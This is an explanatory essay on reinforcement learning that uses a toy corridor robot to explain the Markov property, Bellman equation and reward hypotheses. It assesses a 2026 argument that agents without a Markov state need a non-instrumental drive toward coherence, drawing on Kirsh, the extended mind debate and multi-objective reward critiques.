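# Reward maximisation as an account of agency, and its limits when the state is not Markov

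## Reward, state and the Markov property

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number the system receives at each step. Engineers use this framework to define problems for robots and game-playing programs. Some of the field's leading researchers also offer it as a general account of agency, meant to explain what it is to have a goal and where intelligence comes from. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the account is incomplete for an agent that lacks a Markov state, which is a description of the present that predicts the future just as accurately as the whole past does. A toy example can supply the exact definitions needed to assess this claim.

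### A robot in a corridor

In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the world into the agent, which learns and makes decisions, and the environment, which is everything else.

In a simple example, the agent is a robot in a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. Cell 3 holds a charging dock. Cell 1 has a window, cell 5 has a potted plant, and cells 2 and 4 have plain walls. At each step the robot receives an observation (for now, the number of the cell it is in) and picks an action, left or right. One step later it receives a reward, which is 1 for arriving at the dock and 0 for anything else. Arriving at the dock ends the run, and a step into an end wall leaves the robot where it was.

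*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the textbook chapter that lays out the formalism, treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's wheels and battery therefore count as environment, even though they are parts of the robot. So does the computation of the reward, even if it happens on a chip inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be free to rewrite it. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its environment works and still face a hard problem, as people do with a Rubik's cube.

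What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the total of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that starts in cell 1 and goes straight to the dock collects 0 and then 1, for a return of 0.9. If it bumps into the end wall once before setting off, the return drops to 0.81. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward would count, and a robot in cell 1 would have no reason to prefer right to left. Discounting also keeps the return finite when a task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$.

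A policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. The value of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid S_t = s]$$

If the robot always heads for the dock, cells 2 and 4 have value 1 and cells 1 and 5 have value 0.9. A worse policy might move inwards from cells 1 and 5 but choose a direction by coin toss in cells 2 and 4, which would lower the values to about 0.84 for cells 2 and 4 and 0.76 for cells 1 and 5.

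### The Markov property

So far the observation has been the cell number, and the cell number happens to be all the robot needs. The Markov property states this exactly:

$$\Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) = \Pr(S_{t+1}, R_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, S_{t-1}, A_{t-1}, \dots, S_0, A_0)$$

States have the Markov property if, once you know the present state and action, knowing the earlier ones does not improve your prediction of the next state and reward. A Markov decision process, or MDP, is a set of states with this property, together with actions, rewards and a function $p(s', r|s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ with reward $r$ after action $a$ in state $s$.

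Now the robot has a camera instead of the cell number, and it sees the same plain wall in cells 2 and 4. Suppose it observes a plain wall and moves right. If its previous observation was the window, it must be in cell 2, and it is certain to reach the dock. If its previous observation was the plant, it is in cell 4, and it is certain not to. The past changes the prediction, so the two sides of the equation are not equal and "plain wall" is not a Markov state.

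Only the robot's information has changed, not the corridor. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* makes the general point that the Markov property is best understood as a restriction on the state, not on the process. Harutyunyan and colleagues also use "non-Markov" for cases where the world has a Markov state but the agent's senses or computing power are too limited to access it. Sutton and Barto give the example of Go, where both players can see the whole board, but the position is not a Markov state because the rules forbid repeating earlier positions and give the second player compensation points. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero therefore took as input the current position, the seven before it, and a marker for whose turn it was.

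A state can also fail to be Markov because of the reward. In a version of the task where the robot can pass through the dock, the dock might give a reward and end the run only after the robot has visited both ends of the corridor. The cell number would still predict the next cell perfectly, but not the next reward. Researchers call a reward that depends only on the latest state or experience a Markov reward, and this one is not Markov unless the state also records which ends the robot has visited.

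### Where the Bellman equation uses it

Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate values, and most of the theory behind those estimates runs through one identity, the Bellman equation. It relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. The derivation starts from the fact that a return is the next reward plus a discounted remainder, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$:

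$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1} \mid S_t = s]$$

$$= \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r|s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_{t+1} \mid s, a, r, s']\,\big]$$

$$= \sum_a \pi(a|s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r|s, a)\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

The first line is a substitution, and the second averages over what might happen next. The step from the second line to the third uses the Markov property. The expected remainder depends on the previous state $s$, the action $a$, the reward $r$ and the new state $s'$ in the second line, but only on $s'$ in the third. We can drop the other three because, given $s'$, the future does not depend on how the agent got there, and because the policy also depends only on the current state.

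The equation holds when the states are cell numbers. For the coin-tossing robot it gives $v(2) = \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 0.9\, v(1)$ and $v(1) = 0.9\, v(2)$. Solving these gives the values quoted above, 0.84 for $v(2)$ and 0.76 for $v(1)$.

The Bellman equation fails when camera views are used as states. Suppose the robot goes right at the window and at a plain wall, and left at the plant. Starting from the window, it docks in two steps, for a return of 0.9. Starting from the plant, it moves back and forth between cells 5 and 4 forever, for a return of 0. A single value for "plain wall" must average visits worth 1 and visits worth 0. If that average is 0.5, the Bellman equation assigns $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ to both the window and the plant, when the correct values are 0.9 and 0.

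The problem also affects learning. Many algorithms use this equation for credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions contributed to a later reward. They pass value back from each state to the one before it, so if two different situations are treated as the same state, the credit goes to both.

### The history is always a state

Treating the agent's whole history so far as the state recovers the Markov property in any environment. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, define a history as the sequence $o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots$ of the agent's observations and actions. The property then holds trivially, because no earlier information remains that could improve the prediction.

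The full history settles whether a Markov state exists, but an agent can rarely use it. One problem is the number of possible histories. With $|O|$ possible observations and $|A|$ possible actions, there are $(|O| \cdot |A|)^n$ sequences of length $n$. The corridor has four camera views (window, plain wall, dock, plant) and two actions, so ten steps allow $8^{10}$ sequences, a little over a billion, though most of them could never occur in so simple a place. A worse problem is that no history repeats within one unbroken run, because each is longer than the last. An agent that estimates the value of a state by averaging what followed earlier visits would therefore have nothing to average.

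Agents therefore work with a smaller internal state, $z_t$. In the general scheme that Murphy (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent uses this state to choose an action, then updates it from its old value, the action and the new observation. When the observation reveals the hidden state of the world, the internal state can be a copy of that hidden state, and the problem is an MDP. Otherwise, the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, and the agent has to keep information from earlier steps, such as a running estimate of where it probably is (a "belief state").

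If every run in the corridor starts at one end or the other, it is enough to store which end the robot observed last. That single bit, together with the current view, is a Markov state.

The robot could also leave its memory alone and change the corridor. Suppose a traffic cone stands by the window and the robot can slide it into cell 2. Cells 2 and 4 then look different, and the camera view alone is a Markov state. Without the cone, the best a robot with no memory can do, averaged over the two ends, is to toss a coin at every plain wall, for a return of about 0.76. With the cone in place, it gets 0.9 from either end. Both remedies are forms of state construction, the process by which an agent comes to have a usable state. The textbook formalism allows both, but research has mostly studied the first, and Harutyunyan and colleagues think reward maximisation explains the second badly.

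### Two hypotheses about reward

Two claims about reward have similar names, and people run them together.

The reward hypothesis holds that we can describe any goal or purpose as an attempt to maximise the expected total of a scalar reward. A scalar is a single number, so the hypothesis requires everything an agent is after to fit on one scale. If you want a robot to dock quickly but also not to frighten the cat, there must be a way to assign numbers to events so that their expected total ranks the robot's possible behaviours as you would. Bowling and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Richard Sutton in 2004, while *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021) credits it to both Sutton and Michael Littman. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) describes it as having begun as a device for organising thought about goals, much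 like the expected utility hypothesis in economics before it. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what one requires of a goal, and Bowling and colleagues worked out the exact conditions.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" in the agent's environment. On their view, this single generic objective is "enough to drive behaviour that exhibits most if not all abilities" that researchers study in people, animals and machines. They contrasted this with the idea that each ability needs its own objective, such as parsing for language or segmenting objects for perception.

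You can hold either claim without the other. Someone might grant that a reward function can express every goal and still doubt that an agent pursuing reward would ever develop language or perception, perhaps because the learning would take too long. Someone else might think that a few human purposes can't be put on a single scale and still expect reward, in a rich enough world, to produce every real ability. A definition of intelligence connects the two claims. Bowling and colleagues quote John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If that definition and the reward hypothesis are both right, solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. Sutton accepts the definition and gave it almost word for word in a 2021 discussion published by AIhub. When the other speaker suggested that an agent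 trying to maximise reward in a general setting would become generally intelligent, Sutton replied that this was "not unfair".

Harutyunyan and colleagues present their 2026 argument as a refinement of the second hypothesis for non-Markov worlds, and Precup is an author of both papers. A theorem about which goals a reward function can express therefore bears on their argument only indirectly.

### Instrumentalism, and three kinds of value

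Harutyunyan and colleagues call standard reinforcement learning "purely instrumentalist", meaning that whatever an agent does, it does as a means to reward. This differs from the older use of the word in the philosophy of science, where instrumentalism is the view that theories are tools for prediction and need not be true descriptions. An instrumentalist physicist can use the equations for electrons without committing herself to the existence of electrons. The two views are independent, but they can be combined by treating "the agent maximises reward" as just a useful formula for predicting behaviour. That would leave open what actually drives the agent, which is the point in dispute.

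The word relies on a distinction between three ways of being valuable. Something has instrumental value when it is good for what it leads to. Hardly anyone wants a bus ticket, for example, except to ride the bus. Something has final value when it is worth having for its own sake, as an evening with an old friend can be even if nothing comes of it. Something has constitutive value when it is part of a thing worth having, as singing in tune is part of a good choral performance rather than a cause of it.

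Harutyunyan and colleagues define a constitutive principle as one that makes up a system and is inseparable from it, whereas an instrumental principle serves a separate goal. They add that constitution makes a thing possible. But a means can also make something possible without being part of it, as heating does for a winter concert. To show that some behaviour is constitutive of reward, one would therefore have to show both that it makes reward possible and that it is not simply a means to reward.

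In the corridor, docking serves as the final value. It carries the reward, and the formalism gives no further reason for wanting it. Cell 1, at 0.9, has only instrumental value, because all of its worth comes from the dock two steps away. In this respect, the "value function" mostly measures instrumental value. On the standard account, sliding the cone into cell 2 also has only instrumental value, equal to the extra return it brings later. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that such actions may well raise the return, but deny that this is the principle behind them.

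## The 2026 argument that reward is not enough without a Markov state

Harutyunyan and colleagues hold that an agent without a Markov state needs a second principle of action, and that actions such as sliding the cone, tidying a desk or writing a note come from that principle, not from reward. Precup is thus arguing that the hypothesis she co-wrote in 2021 needs a supplement. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

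1. If the agent has a Markov state, we can treat agent and environment as separate.
2. If it has none, its actions do more than take it from state to state. They also shape what its state is.
3. This produces spatial action, that is, action that arranges the surroundings so that thinking or acting becomes easier.
4. Reward maximisation explains spatial action badly.

Conclusion: without a Markov state, an agent needs another principle beside reward maximisation. (Their candidate is coherence, a drive towards a good fit between agent and surroundings.)

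The scope of the claim varies within the paper. Harutyunyan and colleagues end their argument by calling reward maximisation alone insufficient for *learning* intelligent behaviour, but in their summary of contributions they call it insufficient for intelligent behaviour as such.

The abstract also exists in two versions, and it is unclear which came later. The version in the paper calls for a "non-instrumental" principle. On the proceedings page, Harutyunyan and colleagues omit that word and describe reward maximisation as "not suited to account for" the spatial or relational side of behaviour. They start that version by observing that agents trained with neural networks construct their own states and may never reach a Markov one. The fit between agent and surroundings is "complementary" on the proceedings page and "resonant" in the paper. The proceedings version also changes real numbers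 to complex numbers only in the reward function, while the paper makes this change more broadly. The omission of "non-instrumental" matters most for the argument, because without it the principle could help an agent learn and still serve reward.

### From a missing state to spatial action

Harutyunyan and colleagues find two kinds of independence in the Markov assumption. The first is independence in time, which means that given the present state, the past adds no information about the future. The second, which they call ontological, is a clean boundary between agent and environment. Only the first follows from the definition of the Markov property. In an MDP the next state depends on the agent's action, and a robot that can always read its cell number may still gain by pushing a box out of its way. So premise 2 can't just mean that actions change the world, since that is true in every MDP.

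Premise 2 is true if it is read more narrowly, to mean that without a Markov state, some actions change how much the agent can learn from its observations. The corridor is an example. Before the cone is moved, a robot that sees a plain wall could be in cell 2 or cell 4. After the robot slides the cone, it can only be in cell 4 when it sees one. But this is a weaker claim than saying that the boundary between agent and world has broken down.

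The idea of spatial action comes from Kirsh's *The Intelligent Use of Space* (1995). Kirsh complained that planning research dealt with the order of actions in time and ignored where people put things. He drew on videos of cooking, assembly and packing, observations in shops and workshops, and experiments with Tetris. One cook wanted to arrange sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers evenly around an oval platter she had never used before. She first laid the slices out in rows, one for each vegetable. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so the rows let her see how fast each ingredient was running out without counting. Another cook measured and cut a stick of butter nearly in half, then rested the knife on the measured piece, which marked it as the one to use.

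Kirsh separates arrangements that help physically from those that help by informing. His test uses an imaginary oracle that instantly answers any well-posed question. An action is purely informational if asking the oracle would achieve everything the action does just as well. Turning over a block to read the letter on it is purely informational if the task doesn't depend on which way the block faces. Frying an egg is not, because the egg has to be physically cooked.

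An oracle supplies missing computation as well as missing facts, which is a problem for premise 3. Kirsh imagines a child who has to stack lettered blocks into two towers that read SPACE and MATTERS. The child might first spell the words out on the floor, where it is easy to insert a block between two others, before building upwards. If every letter is visible, the positions of the blocks already form a Markov state. The child lays them out because planning the moves mentally is hard, so spatial action doesn't require hidden information.

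Harutyunyan and colleagues can account for this case, since they count limits on computing power as a form of non-Markovness. But then someone doing long division with all the digits in view also lacks a Markov state, as does any other agent with a finite brain. The argument is then about limited agents in general, and it has to compete with existing theories of how such agents limit how much they think.

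### Result and driving principle

Harutyunyan and colleagues support premise 4 by distinguishing whether an action ends up maximising reward from whether maximising reward is what drives the action. They call the first kind of explanation descriptive and the second normative. Someone who walks to work because she likes the canal also stays fit, but fitness isn't why she walks. Similarly, they say a tidy workspace may and should lead to more reward, but the principle behind the tidying "allows for" that reward and does not emerge from it.

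Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that evolution optimises for reproductive fitness alone, while the animals it produces pursue food, water, social contact and sex. The animals need not represent reproduction as a goal, because it results from their other drives.

This shows that the distinction is real, but it supports Harutyunyan and colleagues less than it might seem to. A drive can be separate inside the animal and still owe its existence to something else. Hunger, for example, is usually explained by hungry ancestors having left more offspring. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is only about how abilities can be understood, so it would still hold if reward had shaped an agent until it tidied for the sake of tidiness. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) similarly grants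 that reward maximisation could in principle give rise to compositional structure in an agent, but questions whether it suffices as a normative theory. The distinction allows for a second drive, but the evidence for one has to come from elsewhere.

### Why notes are hard to learn from reward

Harutyunyan and colleagues look for that evidence in the credit assignment problem. Writing a note or clearing a desk brings no immediate reward, and its benefit comes later, through better choices. The standard Bellman equation makes this benefit even harder to detect because it treats differences between situations that look alike as noise.

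Suppose a robot in the corridor has no memory and tosses a coin at every wall, and sliding the cone into cell 2 takes one step. Starting from the window, the robot can expect a return of 0.76 if it ignores the cone, but only 0.68 if it slides the cone and keeps tossing coins, because of the delay. Sliding the cone raises the return to 0.81 only if the robot has also learned to go right when it sees the cone. But it can't learn this until it has put the cone there a few times, and each of those times looks like a mistake.

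Harutyunyan and colleagues grant that a lucky agent may eventually learn such habits through random exploration and averaging, but they deny that the standard model lets it do so robustly. They also point out that engineers who train neural networks by reinforcement learning routinely add auxiliary objectives to shape the network's internal representation. This practice is good evidence that agents often learn slowly from reward alone. It is weaker evidence for a drive to arrange the surroundings, because these objectives shape representations inside the network, and engineers generally keep them if they lead to more reward.

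In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) analysed a closely related problem for an agent that does have a Markov state. They added "thought states" and "thought actions" to an MDP. A thought action changes only the agent's thought state and earns no reward. In their example, an agent with two thought states moves along a line of ten positions towards a goal at the right-hand end. Its initial policy moves away from the goal in one thought state and towards it in the other. Hanna and Corrado then applied policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and choosing the actions that look best under that evaluation. After one round, the agent had learned to switch thought state first and then head for the goal. After four rounds, it skipped the thought action when it was near the goal, and after ten, it went straight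 to the goal from any position.

They also proved two general results. An optimal policy never takes a thought action, because each one delays the reward, and the agent could have taken the action it was going to take anyway. While the agent is still learning, though, a thought action can be worth taking. If policy improvement replaces an ordinary action with a thought action that leads from thought state $\tau$ to $\tau'$ in situation $s$, then

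$$v_\pi(s, \tau') > v_\pi(s, \tau)$$

In words, the current policy must already do better from the new thought state than from the old one.

Sliding the cone likewise increases reward only if the robot already acts better when it sees a cone. So reward alone can teach an action that only prepares the agent, provided that the starting policy is suitable. This partly undermines premise 4, but Harutyunyan and colleagues still have a point, because the suitable starting policy has to come from somewhere. A robot that at first chooses at random at every wall doesn't have one, while Hanna and Corrado report that open-source language models do before reinforcement learning begins.

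### Against partial observability

Harutyunyan and colleagues think that the POMDP, the usual model for an agent without a Markov state, misdescribes the agent's problem. It treats the problem as ignorance of an ideal description that exists independently of any agent, which the agent must approximate by collecting evidence. They acknowledge that it is reassuring to have the full history to fall back on, but object that POMDP methods reconstruct what has happened, when the agent could act on its surroundings so that it has less to reconstruct. The state it builds that way is also specific to the agent, just as the rows of vegetables suit an agent that is good at judging length by eye.

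Mathematically, a POMDP can easily represent the cone. If the hidden state includes the cone's position and the actions include sliding it, the best memoryless policy will slide the cone whenever doing so increases expected reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues have identified a habit of researchers and a contestable view of what states are, not a limit on what the formalism can represent.

Harutyunyan and colleagues base their alternative on Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty. Heidegger distinguished things that are ready-to-hand, which we use without attending to them, from things that are present-at-hand, which we regard as detached objects. A door handle is ready-to-hand when you open the door without noticing it, and present-at-hand when it has come off and you are examining it. Heidegger held that practical use is more basic and that detached observation derives from it. Harutyunyan and colleagues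 class Markov states as always present-at-hand and want a theory that starts from the ready-to-hand. From Merleau-Ponty they take the method of phenomenology, which describes experience from the first person. Described this way, an agent without a Markov state has no outside view of the true state to measure itself against. Their notion of coherence also draws on his idea that skilled action tends to reduce a felt disequilibrium.

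All this bears much more on what a state is than on premise 4. Equipment is *for* something, so the view that we first meet the world as equipment fits instrumentalism rather well. One can also accept that states are subjective without adding a drive. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) treats a state representation as the agent's own way of separating what matters to its goals from what doesn't, so goals and states depend on each other.

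### Otto's notebook

Harutyunyan and colleagues take their main example of spatial action from *The Extended Mind*, in which the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking can take place partly outside the head. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he carries a notebook everywhere and writes in it whatever he learns. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks there too.

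Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think we should say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the entry plays the same role for him as memory does for her. A twin of Otto with an identical body and brain who had written "51st Street" by mistake would have a different belief and walk to a different street.

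This rests on what philosophers call the parity principle. If some part of the world does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. Not all written notes qualify, but Otto's notebook does because he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant, can easily get at the information, automatically trusts what he reads, and consciously endorsed each entry when he wrote it. Clark and Chalmers consider the last condition debatable.

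In reinforcement learning, an agent can reach the same end by learning an internal memory or by learning a policy for writing to and reading from an external one. Harutyunyan and colleagues add that agents may prefer external memory even when they could use internal memory, because it's easier, just as long multiplication is easier on paper.

Harutyunyan and colleagues describe the later literature in three waves. The first is the parity principle itself, which people often read as a claim about offloading work onto the world. In the second, philosophers including John Sutton (not the computer scientist Richard Sutton) argued that a notebook needn't do what memory does, as long as it works well together with the brain. Clark and Chalmers had already described language in a similar way, as a complement to our inner states and not a mirror of them. In the third wave, agents continuously make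 sense of things in collaboration with their surroundings, rather than using the world as a passive store, and the sense forms across the boundary between them. Harutyunyan and colleagues think that reinforcement learning has barely got past the first wave, and they want their principle to fit the third.

Adams and Aizawa oppose the thesis in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, which opens with a joke that asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4 and answers that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that interacting with a thinker, however closely, does not make a thing part of the thinking, and they call the inference that it does the coupling-constitution fallacy. They also ask for a "mark of the cognitive", some feature that makes a process a case of thinking, and deny that the symbols in a notebook have it. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution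 Fallacy*, reports that they accept that minds could extend beyond the body and deny only that ours do.

Clark answered in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that their objections do not undermine the case for extension. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, also reject the charge of fallacy, but they think there is a good question behind it about when cognition spreads across a coupled system. On their view, the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean. Harutyunyan and colleagues try to sidestep the dispute. They focus on how well brain and notebook fit together, which they think is the same whether or not the notebook is part of the mind.

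For the argument about reward, why Otto writes in his notebook matters more than whether the notebook is part of his memory. Clark and Chalmers explain his walk to the museum by his desire to visit it and his belief about its address. On that explanation, Otto has an ordinary instrumental reason to keep a notebook, since he would get lost without one. An instrumentalist could accept that his mind extends into the notebook, and someone who sides with Adams and Aizawa against that view could still think that a separate drive makes him write. The third wave comes closest to supporting premise 4, because it treats making sense of things as something agents do all the time, whatever else they are doing. A defender of the premise would still have to show that agents don't do this for what it brings them.

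### Offloading as a way to save effort

An instrumentalist can accept everything so far about cooks, cones and notebooks. Thinking takes time and memory is unreliable, so an agent that wants reward should use both sparingly. Such an agent maximises its expected return minus a penalty for the thinking and other effort involved. Suppose a museum visit is worth 10 to someone who would remember the address seven times out of ten, and writing it down carries a penalty of 1 but makes arrival certain. Relying on memory is worth 7 and writing the note is worth 9, so a reward-maximiser writes the note. This is the approach of bounded rationality, the study of how agents with limited resources should think and decide.

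Kirsh, whose idea Harutyunyan and colleagues build on, explained spatial action without a second drive. In Kirsh's account, space is a resource to manage, like time, memory and energy, and using it well reduces the demands of a task to a workable level. Kirsh's related article, *Complementary Strategies*, defines a complementary strategy as organising activity that recruits external elements "to reduce cognitive loads".

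They answer that the agent would have to perceive all the relevant costs of computation. It would also swap one hard optimisation problem for another, since choosing how to think is itself a decision problem (researchers model it as a "meta-MDP", an MDP one level up). They call this second-order instrumentalism, because the agent treats its own thinking as another means to reward, and they hold that their earlier objections apply to it too. They also see a danger of infinite regress. If the agent must work out whether a note is worth writing, it must first work out whether that calculation is worth doing, and so on.

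The regress looks like the weakest of these answers. It threatens an agent that calculates at every level, but an agent can stop calculating, as someone does when they write down every appointment out of habit. The agent in Hanna and Corrado's example never represents what it loses by thinking. Thinking takes up a time step, so discounting shrinks the eventual reward, and the agent learns in the ordinary way when to stop thinking and move. The regress would also threaten an agent with a drive for well-organised surroundings, which has to settle how long to organise before it cooks anything, and if that agent can do this without calculation, so can the reward-maximiser.

 

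The worry about costs is harder to answer, because the instrumentalist has to say what the costs are. Kirsh concedes that we generally can't make meaningful quantitative estimates of the computation people save by arranging things. A theory that can posit whatever cost fits the behaviour could explain any amount of tidying, including tidying that wastes time. The instrumentalist therefore needs a measure of cost that doesn't depend on the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

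### From "makes reward possible" to "is a separate drive"

Harutyunyan and colleagues postulate that coherence makes successful reward-seeking possible, and they conclude from this that coherence is constitutive. That doesn't follow, because heating can make a winter concert possible without being part of the performance. The argument gives even less support for a separate drive towards coherence, since an agent could want coherence only as a means to reward. Adams and Aizawa see a similar gap in the extended mind thesis, where close interaction with a thing is supposed to make it part of the thinking.

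An agent would show evidence of a separate drive if it organised its surroundings even when doing so lowered its reward, after accounting for time and effort. Harutyunyan and colleagues mention expert Tetris players, who rotate falling pieces more than they need to, and call their strategy mildly suboptimal. But it is suboptimal only in the number of button presses. If turning a piece on the screen is faster than imagining it turned, the extra presses are worth making.

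### From "hard to learn from reward" to "not explained by reward"

The combination of a safe is almost impossible to learn by trial and error if the only reward comes when the door opens. But someone who dials it correctly still does so to get what's inside. The credit assignment problem concerns only how an agent learns which action to take, which is a separate question from what the action is for.

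A weaker inference does hold. If agents regularly organise their surroundings well, and reward could not have taught them to do so in the experience they had, then the ability came from something else, which might be evolution, instruction, imitation or a built-in preference for orderly surroundings. This supports the milder conclusion that reward alone is insufficient for *learning* intelligent behaviour. It supports a non-instrumental principle only if the source is the built-in preference, since a person who learned from her mother to keep a diary may keep it purely to avoid missing trains.

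### Testing the premises

Premises 1 and 2 are mostly matters of definition and modelling, so experiments can do little to test them. Premise 3 is empirical, and one could test it by giving people or artificial agents the same task with and without a Markov state and counting how often they rearrange things. Kirsh's oracle suggests a variation in which the salad cook has a display showing how many slices of each vegetable remain, to see whether she still lays them out in rows. If she stops, she was using the rows for information, but if she carries on, they had some other use or she does it from habit.

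Premise 4 contains a claim about learning and a claim about drives, which need different tests. To test the claim about learning, one could train agents on reward alone in a world where they can leave marks or move objects, and compare them with agents that have an additional objective and the same amount of experience. If the agents trained on reward alone learn to use the marks reliably, that counts against the claim that the standard model can't robustly produce such behaviour. Research on artificial agents that use objects as memory, such as *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026), is relevant to this question.

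One could test the claim about drives by raising the penalty for organising until organising lowers the agent's total reward, counting time and effort. Experiments on when people choose to set themselves reminders come close to this design. An agent that cares only about reward should organise less as the penalty rises, while one with a separate drive should keep organising for a while. The agent would need enough time to unlearn old habits, because a habit learned through reward can persist after it stops being rewarded.

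## Philosophical arguments for and against reward as the only driver

The claim that agents act only for reward had critics before Harutyunyan and colleagues, and similar claims about self-interest had critics centuries earlier. Some critics think a single number can't represent everything people and animals care about. Others think the claim doesn't explain behaviour because it would fit any behaviour.

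### One reward in a rich world

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and his co-authors argue largely from examples. One is a squirrel whose reward is satiation, or negative hunger. To keep its hunger low, the squirrel has to pick out good nuts, handle them in wind and snow, decide where to hide them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff about its hiding places to prevent theft. Perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence all serve this one goal without needing goals of their own.

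A squirrel's varied abilities come from its world rather than its reward. Silver and colleagues make the same point with an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well, it might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help and build a corporation that collects pebbles. They infer that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities if the environment is complex enough.

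"Reward is enough" (2021) also argues that reward gives a fuller account of each ability than a specialised objective does. Researchers often treat perception as labelling examples correctly, but the cost of mistaking a crocodile for a log depends on whether you are walking or swimming. Looking round for a predator takes time and energy, so an agent has to decide whether to look. Some perception also requires action, such as hitting a nut with a rock to see if it breaks. The paper's hypothesis therefore already covers epistemic action, which is action taken to gain information, and treats it as a means to reward.

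The argument about social intelligence is similar. Game theorists often look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by being the only one to change. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against anyone. But if your opponent plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each, you can play paper every time, win half the games and lose only a quarter. A reward-maximiser treats the opponent as part of the environment and learns to exploit the habit. If the opponent adapts, the reward-maximiser has to become less predictable.

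A single principle is attractive partly because it explains why an ability exists. If we describe perception as classification, we can say that an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but not why it does so. A single goal also explains how abilities fit together. Researchers once tackled openings, tactics and endgames in Go separately, and had great trouble combining them. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned all of these together and discovered new openings, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every earlier step.

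Critics dispute how much of this success reward can explain. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat pointed out that AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of representing board positions and a method for searching through moves. He compared this to early learning experiments in which pigeons pecked a lit key for grain. Psychologists thought the choice of key was arbitrary, and only years later found that pigeons peck lit keys even without a reward. In Roitblat's view, reward can select among the available actions but can't create them.

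Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge is innate, and they credit it to evolution. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. A learner can also use familiar actions to do something new, as a typist uses the same keys to write an original sentence. But Roitblat's point still matters for explaining why a particular trained agent has an ability. The ability may come mostly from what the agent started with. In Hanna and Corrado's example, an agent learned to take thought actions only because its initial policy suited them.

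### More than one thing worth having

Vamplew and colleagues accept that a single reward is enough for learning, knowledge and imitation, but deny that it is enough for social life or the full use of language, where an agent has to balance conflicting goals. Someone who talks a friend into a favour, for example, also wants to keep the friend's trust. They would replace the single reward with a vector containing one number for each objective.

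"Reward is enough" (2021) argues that a single reward can be a weighted combination of several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums can't pick out every sensible compromise. Suppose a robot reads to two children before bed. It can read ten pages to one child or four pages to each, because swapping books takes time. The parents judge an evening by the child who heard less, so they prefer four pages each. No weighted sum of the pages each child hears produces this preference. With equal weights, reading to one child scores 10 and reading to both scores 8. Unequal weights widen the gap in favour of reading only to the child with the larger weight. Choosing one child by coin toss gives each an average of five pages, but one of them still goes without a story every night.

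A scalar reward can still express what the parents want. They could reward the robot at bedtime according to how many pages it read to whichever child heard fewer. The state would then have to record how much the robot has read to each child, because the reward depends on it. The example is therefore an argument against weighted sums on the original state, but not against scalar reward in general.

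A strict order of priority is harder to express as a single reward. Suppose that no gain in cleanliness could make up for even the slightest increase in risk to a child. If risk comes in a few fixed levels and cleanliness runs from 0 to 100, the designer can make each step up in safety worth 101 points. But if risk varies continuously, no single numerical scale can represent this priority. Each level of risk would need its own interval on the number line for cleanliness to vary along, and there are more levels of risk than non-overlapping intervals. It is doubtful that anyone has such priorities, though, since even parents who say that nothing matters more than safety accept the small risk of driving their children to the shops to buy milk.

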